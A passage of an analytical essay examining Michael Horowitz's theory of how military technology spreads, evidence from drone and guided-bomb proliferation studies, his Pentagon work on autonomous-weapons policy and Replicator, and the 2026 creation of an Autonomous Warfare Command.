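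That would not make the American position safe. Leading militaries often struggle to imagine disruptive uses of new technology, and believe they are ahead until it is too late. If China's military developed battle-management algorithms sooner, or was more willing to use them, it might gain an advantage in the Asia-Pacific that the United States would find hard to copy.

Horowitz expected governments to rush whether or not a technological lead lasts. They would fear falling behind permanently if it does, and they would have to move quickly just to keep up if it doesn't. Algorithms are also harder to count than aircraft carriers, so governments would tend to assume the worst about their rivals. He allowed for a mix of the two scenarios, which is realistic but makes his forecast hard to prove wrong.

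By late 2026 there was some evidence that a lead in AI would be short and some that it could last. Chinese companies were releasing powerful AI models for anyone to download, and the best of these were some months behind the leading American models, whereas stealth had taken other countries decades to copy. But the United States was also limiting China's access to advanced AI chips, which can slow a rival only if computing power is still hard to get. The gap between these general-purpose models indicates what each military has to work with, but it is a poor measure of how well either uses AI.

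### Evidence from drones and guided bombs

Horowitz and several co-authors also collected data on how earlier technologies had spread. In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) built the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones and found that whether a country gets them depends on both its reasons for wanting them and its ability to get them. Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek drones. Democracies and autocracies were more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed ones. Technological capacity strongly predicted which countries would get the most sophisticated models.

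Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, then tracked the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019. They too found that security threats such as terrorism were not its only cause.

These findings fit adoption capacity theory fairly well, since only the simpler drones are cheap. *The Proliferation of Drone Warfare*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, applies the theory directly, arguing that commercial demand lowers the price of drones while the need for trained operators slows their adoption. Drones also suit a task that most militaries already prioritize, fighting terrorism.

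Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) summarised a related study by Fuhrmann, Horowitz and Sarah Kreps in *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*. Almost a dozen countries reportedly had armed drones by then. The researchers concluded that any American monopoly on cutting-edge drones was over, but Fuhrmann said few drones were as capable as the Reaper.

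Horowitz gives sellers less attention in his theory. CNAS (2024) reports that China, Turkey and Iran have developed low-cost military drones and are willing to export them. The six countries that acquired their first military drones in 2022 all got the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. The United States had held back its exports under an international agreement on missile technology, which left room for Chinese and Turkish competitors. A country with little technological capacity can therefore get armed drones if it finds a willing seller.

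In *Proliferated Drones*, CNAS also distinguishes basic drones, which are too widespread for anyone to stop, from sensitive components whose spread the United States can still slow. It puts advanced autonomy in the second group, alongside stealth. Horowitz treated autonomy and stealth as opposites in his 2017 claim, so CNAS's grouping is a reason to doubt that everything in the Third Offset would spread at the same speed.

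Guided bombs are better evidence of how long the second offset lasted. American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam for five years, flying nearly 900 sorties and losing 11 planes, before laser-guided bombs destroyed it (The Economist, *Smart bombs have gone global*, 2021). For *Who Gets Smart?* (2023), Kahn and Horowitz compiled a dataset on which countries acquired such bombs between 1960 and 2017. Countries facing threats at home or abroad were more likely to get them. The effect of those threats depended on the type of government and on how ready a country was to ratify treaties on the law of war, which precise weapons can make easier to obey. National wealth, measured by GDP per person, appeared to be fundamental.

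Many observers in the early 1990s expected precision strike to spread quickly, but its spread was more complicated, according to *Precision Strike* in The National Interest. *The ephemeral offset strategy* (2016), a commentary in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, judged that competitors were "only now" really catching up with the second offset. By that estimate, the American lead had lasted about 25 years after the 1991 Gulf War.

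The Strategist attributes the long lead mainly to other countries being unable to afford to compete, rather than to the technology. The Soviet Union was collapsing in the 1980s, and China's economy had not yet taken off. The importance of wealth in Kahn and Horowitz's data is consistent with this explanation. If it is correct, a richer China would catch up faster this time, even if the technologies were just as hard to copy.

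The bomb data leave out guided missiles, which is a large gap for anyone interested in the Third Offset because missiles were the main reason the Pentagon feared China's A2/AD defences. A country can also own guided bombs without the sensors and communications needed to find targets for them, and these systems were a large part of the American advantage.

These studies are harder still to apply to AI. Researchers can usually identify a drone or a bomb and record when a country acquired it, but AI may arrive as a software update to equipment the country already owns, and outsiders may never learn of it. The studies also measure who has a weapon, while Horowitz's theory is largely about who can use one well. A similar dataset on Soviet aircraft carriers would have counted the ships without showing that the Soviet navy failed to use them well.

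### Objections: complexity and comparative advantage

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, think copying has become harder. In The Diplomat's *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (2019), Andrea Gilli said that the most advanced weapons had become dramatically harder to imitate over the past 150 years because they had become so much more complex. The Gillis think China could not simply take advantage of American research to make something like a fifth-generation fighter, but would first have to build up the necessary industry and scientific knowledge itself.

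A companion article in The Diplomat, *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property Theft Doomed?* (2019), points out that this contradicts an assumption behind the Third Offset. The Pentagon believed information technology would help competitors erase a first-mover advantage faster than ever.

Fighter aircraft show how people can read the same evidence differently. In *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy*, Sadler (2016), a US Navy captain, contrasted China's J-20, which he said China had built and flown within two years, with the American F-35, which was seven years behind schedule. He thought Russia and China kept up by stealing and copying, and that their own work on autonomous weapons could make any American lead temporary. The Strategist agreed that a long lead was unlikely, but did not expect Chinese or Russian stealth fighters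 to match the F-22 or F-35. A first flight is much stronger evidence that a country can build a stealthy-looking aircraft than that the aircraft is as good as the original.

Gilli and Gilli had already examined Horowitz's theory in a 2014 article, using suicide terrorism as the case. He replied in January 2015, and they answered him in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). In 2018 he accepted part of their argument about advanced weapons, citing their forthcoming work to support his scenario of slow diffusion and extending it to AI. But he also called stealth "an outlier", harder to copy than other military technologies of the past few hundred years. After their article was published, he and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to it in *Correspondence: Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019).

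The two sides can both be right, because Gilli and Gilli are writing about complete weapons, while Horowitz's strongest examples are components and cheap devices with a civilian market. Much of the Third Offset falls in between. Image recognition may spread easily, but few countries could reproduce a system as complex as Work's network of missiles that learn from each other during an attack. If so, the hardest part of the strategy to build would also be the part most likely to give a lasting lead.

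A study of patents is more damaging to Horowitz's theory. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (2017), in the journal Defence and Peace Economics, examined patents held by organisations that serve the defence sector and found no difference in how fast civilian and military technologies spread. Patents held by government agencies spread no faster or slower than those held by firms. The owner's technological experience mattered more.

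The theory could still be right despite this result, because patents are a limited measure. Militaries keep some of their most important work secret, and a sample of defence organisations leaves out many of the consumer companies that Horowitz had in mind. But his claim that commercial technology spreads faster rests mainly on historical examples such as railways, while the patent study is a direct statistical comparison. The study should lower confidence in the claim, at least as a general rule.

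James Hasik, who taught at the National Defense University in Washington, doubted that the Pentagon had picked the right technologies. An offset should use something the United States does well and its opponent cannot do. In *Beyond the Third Offset*, Hasik (2018) granted that American software companies had led the world for decades, but he was not convinced that AI and autonomy would remain American strengths relative to China. Russian and Chinese firms could get the same commercial technology, and he thought Alphabet, Uber or Ford might well build a reliable self-driving truck before any defence contractor did. He hoped the Pentagon would spend its research money on mainly military uses and leave the rest to industry. Horowitz's second scenario leads to similar advice, because a lead would last longest in military-only AI.

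Hasik also asked whether AI might help China offset American strengths, rather than the reverse. American forces fighting far from home depend on ports, supply depots, large airbases and aircraft carriers. If AI makes guided weapons better at destroying such concentrated targets, and the technology becomes generally available, China could gain more from it than the United States. Horowitz saw much of the same danger, since he had expected commercial technology to help more countries build A2/AD defences. He wanted the American military to respond by adapting faster.

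Hasik suggested relying less on new technology. Stealth was still an American advantage, and the Pentagon could put more missiles on more ships without a major technical advance. Lasers might shoot down missiles cheaply and so help with the kind of cost problem in Horowitz's Patriot example, but engineers had been promising a breakthrough for perhaps 50 years. He also proposed a distant blockade of China's sea trade. This would keep American ships away from most of China's missiles and require no lead in AI, but it would work slowly and do little for an ally under attack.

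## Horowitz at the Pentagon, 2022–2024, and his views since

After years of urging the Pentagon to adopt new technology faster, Horowitz worked there from April 2022 to August 2024. His CV lists two titles for that period, director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities.

### What his office could decide

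Colin Kahl, then under secretary of defense for policy, hired Horowitz to set up the office. In Krueger's 2025 profile for Penn's alumni magazine, Kahl said its job was to look ahead for technologies the military might need and to work out how to integrate them. Sasha Baker, Horowitz's direct boss, said he built relationships with the budget, strategy and acquisition staffs and helped them identify which systems were worth buying. His office could advise, draft policy and persuade, but the services bought most weapons and Congress controlled the money.

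His official statements are weak evidence of what he personally thought. In *Hypersonic Weapons in the Context of the National Defense Strategy*, Horowitz (2023) told a House subcommittee that he was presenting the department's view of these very fast missiles. He said it was "not enough to simply spend and produce more" because the military also had to build the weapons into new ways of operating. That agrees with his theory of adoption capacity, but Work had said much the same in 2015, and another official might have given the same testimony.

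### The rules on autonomous weapons

Horowitz oversaw the office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the new version in January 2023. The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

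Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive requires realistic testing against an enemy trying to defeat the weapon, and controls that a trained operator can understand. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

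Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before they enter service. The first reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Requests went to the under secretary for policy, marked for the attention of the director of Horowitz's office, so he helped run the process, but more senior officials made the decisions.

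Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and so are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking incoming objects such as missiles. The exemption for defensive systems does not cover weapons that target people.

Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original policy, compared it with the new version in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The phrase about human judgement did not change from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Scharre writes that the new limit on area means the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. A weapon now needs a fresh review if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially. A new working group advises the services on whether a weapon needs a review, and programme officials have to record why a weapon is exempt.

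Other changes loosened the rules. Testing once had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as intended and now has to "provide sufficient confidence". The 2012 version exempted defensive weapons from special approval only if they were on the base or vehicle they protected and people were present. The new version also lets a supervised weapon defend an uncrewed ship without that approval. The 2012 version required that a semi-autonomous weapon on a drone not pick new targets if it lost contact with its operator. The new version omits that requirement, although a drone designed to pick its own targets would now count as autonomous and normally need senior review.

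An official quoted by DoD ManTech called the update "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the update missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version, including what level of human judgement is "appropriate". These assessments are compatible, since the revision made the procedure much clearer but left the central standard as vague as before.

The directive is consistent with Horowitz's position in 2017, when he wanted people to keep control of decisions on the use of force. But its standard for human judgement was already more than ten years old. Kahl told Krueger that Horowitz had helped draft one of the first directives on autonomous weapons while at the Pentagon in 2013, but the original dates from November 2012, so there is no good reason to credit him with the standard's wording. The new directive's clearer procedure may also have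 served his interest in faster adoption, because the old one had not told the services where to send a request.

### The Political Declaration

In February 2023, at a meeting in The Hague, the United States announced a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It is a policy statement that other governments can endorse, not a treaty. The text, reproduced in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, calls for accountable use of military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control". Under the declaration, states should weigh risks against benefits, minimise unintended bias and accidents, and apply safeguards throughout a system's life.

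Support for the declaration grew quickly at first. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reported 47 endorsing states in November 2023. *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reports 54 by the following March and counts ten measures in the declaration. Krueger gives 58 for November 2024, including Britain, Ukraine, Israel and Germany. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had not endorsed it.

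Krueger writes that Horowitz wrote the declaration, though "wrote" may overstate his part, since diplomatic texts usually pass through several departments. Horowitz said that one of its sources was an article he had written with a former Penn undergraduate. He did not name the article, but it was probably one of several he lists from 2020 and 2021 with Lauren Kahn, a former student, on confidence-building measures for military AI (steps that make accidents and misunderstandings between rivals less likely). These two accounts are the best evidence that his academic work affected policy.

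### Replicator

Replicator, launched in 2023, was a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems in the Indo-Pacific by August 2025. The evidence for Horowitz's role comes from Krueger's profile and from Horowitz himself, not from an official record. In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, an early 2025 interview for the podcast ChinaTalk, he told Schneider that he "helped drive" Replicator. He credited the Defense Innovation Unit, formerly DIUx, with carrying it out.

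The first part of the plan needed less than $1 billion, or about 0.05 per cent of the defence budget. To move that money from other programmes, officials had to give Congress more than 40 briefings, many by Hicks. Horowitz thought Congress should oversee spending, but saw this effort as proof that the budget system was too slow.

In autumn 2025, after Replicator's deadline, he described its results to Lindsay in *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview. He said the programme "had some successes", but critics had questioned some of the technologies and whether there was enough money. He had wanted ten times as much. He did not say how many systems had been delivered, so his account does not show whether Replicator met its target.

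Replicator is the clearest link between his time in office and his earlier views. In 2016 he recommended cheap weapons in large numbers, and his later call for more Replicator money was his own position as well as the department's. This doesn't show that his earlier advice led to the programme, since by 2023 many other people had reason to want large numbers of drones because of the war in Ukraine.

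### Precise mass

Since leaving office, Horowitz has built much of his argument around what he calls "precise mass", meaning large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. He attributes this to better AI and autonomy, commercial manufacturing, and the spread of precision guidance, a technology now about 50 years old. Almost any country, as well as armed groups such as Yemen's Houthis, can now carry out some kind of precision strike.

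His main example is the Red Sea, where the Houthis launched drones costing $20,000 to $50,000 at American ships, and the Navy shot them down with missiles costing $2 million, 40 to 100 times as much. He granted that a wealthy country can afford this for a while, but argued that it could not in a war with China. He had made the same argument in 2017 with the example of the Patriot missile and the quadcopter, but the Red Sea is better evidence because the attacks lasted almost two years.

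Horowitz favours a "high-low mix" that pairs a few expensive systems, such as stealthy bombers and submarines, with a great many cheap, replaceable ones. Iran's Shahed-136 drone is much less capable than a $3 million American cruise missile, but a large salvo can wear down air defences and clear a path for better weapons. Horowitz mentioned a planned cruise missile that would cost $150,000 to $300,000, compared with $1 million or more for some existing ones.

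In these two interviews, and in another from early 2026, he did not mention the Third Offset by name. He came closest to looking back on it when he told Krueger that the United States had once had "a generation-long lead" and that China's advances and the spread of technology had eroded it. Precise mass departs from the idea of an offset, because Horowitz now wants the United States to have numbers as well as technology.

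### What he takes from Ukraine

Horowitz expects a war over Taiwan to require different weapons from those used in Ukraine, because the distances are much greater, but he thinks the lessons about autonomy and numbers still apply. His fellow guest on ChinaTalk, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, gave an example of the value of autonomy. Ukrainian drone operators had told Joshi that an average pilot hit the target perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the time, partly because of Russian jamming. With software that guides the drone over the last few hundred metres, the rate rose above 80 per cent after about half an hour of training.

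If those figures are right, a unit that needed at least five drones for each hit would need little more than one. The figures come from what operators and companies told a journalist, and companies have a reason to choose flattering numbers. Horowitz called the change "a game changer". He said people had argued for decades that autonomy could defeat jamming but had never seen it work on this scale.

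He was less sure about swarms. Weapons that communicate with each other emit signals that an enemy can jam or hack, so he suggested that one person might oversee about 50 that do not communicate at all. Cheap weapons that fly the last stretch alone are easier to build and harder to jam than the networked missiles Work described in 2015, but they lack the shared learning that would have made Work's network hard to copy.

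### Accepting more risk

In the same conversation, Horowitz argued that the Pentagon should accept more risk when it buys cheap systems. The military will replace them within a few years, so one failure matters less than it would for a submarine that has to last decades. He said the existing procurement process was meant to reduce risk, yet every major weapons programme was late, over budget or both.

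Schneider told Horowitz that Bill LaPlante, the Pentagon's top acquisition official under President Biden, had advised people to ask when any exciting new project would go into production, how many units there would be and what each would cost. Horowitz replied that LaPlante "thinks that it's still 1995". Horowitz had a point about attitudes, since someone who values only a few excellent weapons will undervalue cheap ones. But LaPlante's questions were reasonable, and Horowitz doesn't answer the one about numbers in his own account of Replicator.

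Joshi argued that Congress will not tolerate failure unless it trusts the people spending the money. Horowitz agreed that every rule the appropriations committees have came from something the Pentagon did, and called for a new bargain with the committees.

Between 2014 and 2018, Horowitz mostly blamed the military services for the slow adoption of new technology. By 2025 his explanation had broadened, with more weight on the budget process, which takes two years to fund a new idea even when all goes well, and on a system in which "fourteen different people can say no". His time in office may have changed his mind, though he did not say so. He told Lindsay that the Pentagon deserved a C+ to B− for adopting new technology.

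### Autonomous weapons and human control

Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the military use of Anthropic's models. Discussing the dispute with Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz agreed with Anthropic that large language models were not ready to control autonomous weapons, but said the Pentagon was not trying to use them that way. He also objected to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", because nobody knew what it meant. About 40 militaries had used some kind of autonomous weapon since the 1980s, such as the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship. In October he and Kahn argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous.

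In recent interviews, he has also clarified how much people would still decide, which he had left vague in 2017. He says a person must always be responsible for the use of force but need not supervise a weapon all the way to impact. He told Lindsay that nobody supervises a bullet after a soldier fires it. The comparison works for a missile aimed at a chosen target, but it is weaker for a weapon that searches an area and selects its own target, because that weapon, unlike a bullet, could choose the wrong person.

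His reasons for defending human control have also changed. In 2017, one reason was that machines could not make complex decisions. By 2026 he was saying that if a machine hits the right target more reliably than a tired 18-year-old, it is the better weapon. That leaves accountability as his main argument for keeping people in charge.

Horowitz worried more about how generals would use AI than about drones. Commanders already use the Maven Smart System, a dashboard that combines intelligence from many sources and may increasingly recommend what to do. Senior leaders who know little about AI could trust it too much, a problem known as automation bias, and the training and procedures that guide soldiers do not necessarily apply to them. This concern seriously qualifies his earlier support for people working with machines, because a person who accepts whatever the software suggests adds very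 little. Directive 3000.09 does little to address the problem because it covers only weapons, not planning dashboards.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

By late 2026 the Pentagon's leaders had decided that the existing services were not adopting drones fast enough. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the command was meant to address an acquisition system that could not keep pace with technology. Each service will also set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. Scanlon (2026) reported in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* that the Army had already ordered the creation of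 a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command.

A Pentagon memo of 30 November set the timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and that the Pentagon will send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. The Pentagon was also to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

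The plan fits Horowitz's diagnosis of organisational resistance quite well. He argued in 2014 that robots threaten established careers, and a separate command with its own career fields would let officers rise without flying fighters or commanding ships. Hegseth also wants it to have "service-like authorities", which would make it less dependent on the services' priorities. But resistance is only part of the problem. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, identified eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as the case study. The official case for the command relies heavily on the argument that procurement is too slow, a problem Horowitz had also come to emphasise by 2025.

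A new headquarters could also make matters worse if the services came to see drones as someone else's job. In early December 2026 the command still had no permanent commander and no legislation supporting it. Its creation is good evidence that senior officials share Horowitz's worry about slow adoption, but it is too early to tell whether the services will give up money and people for the command.
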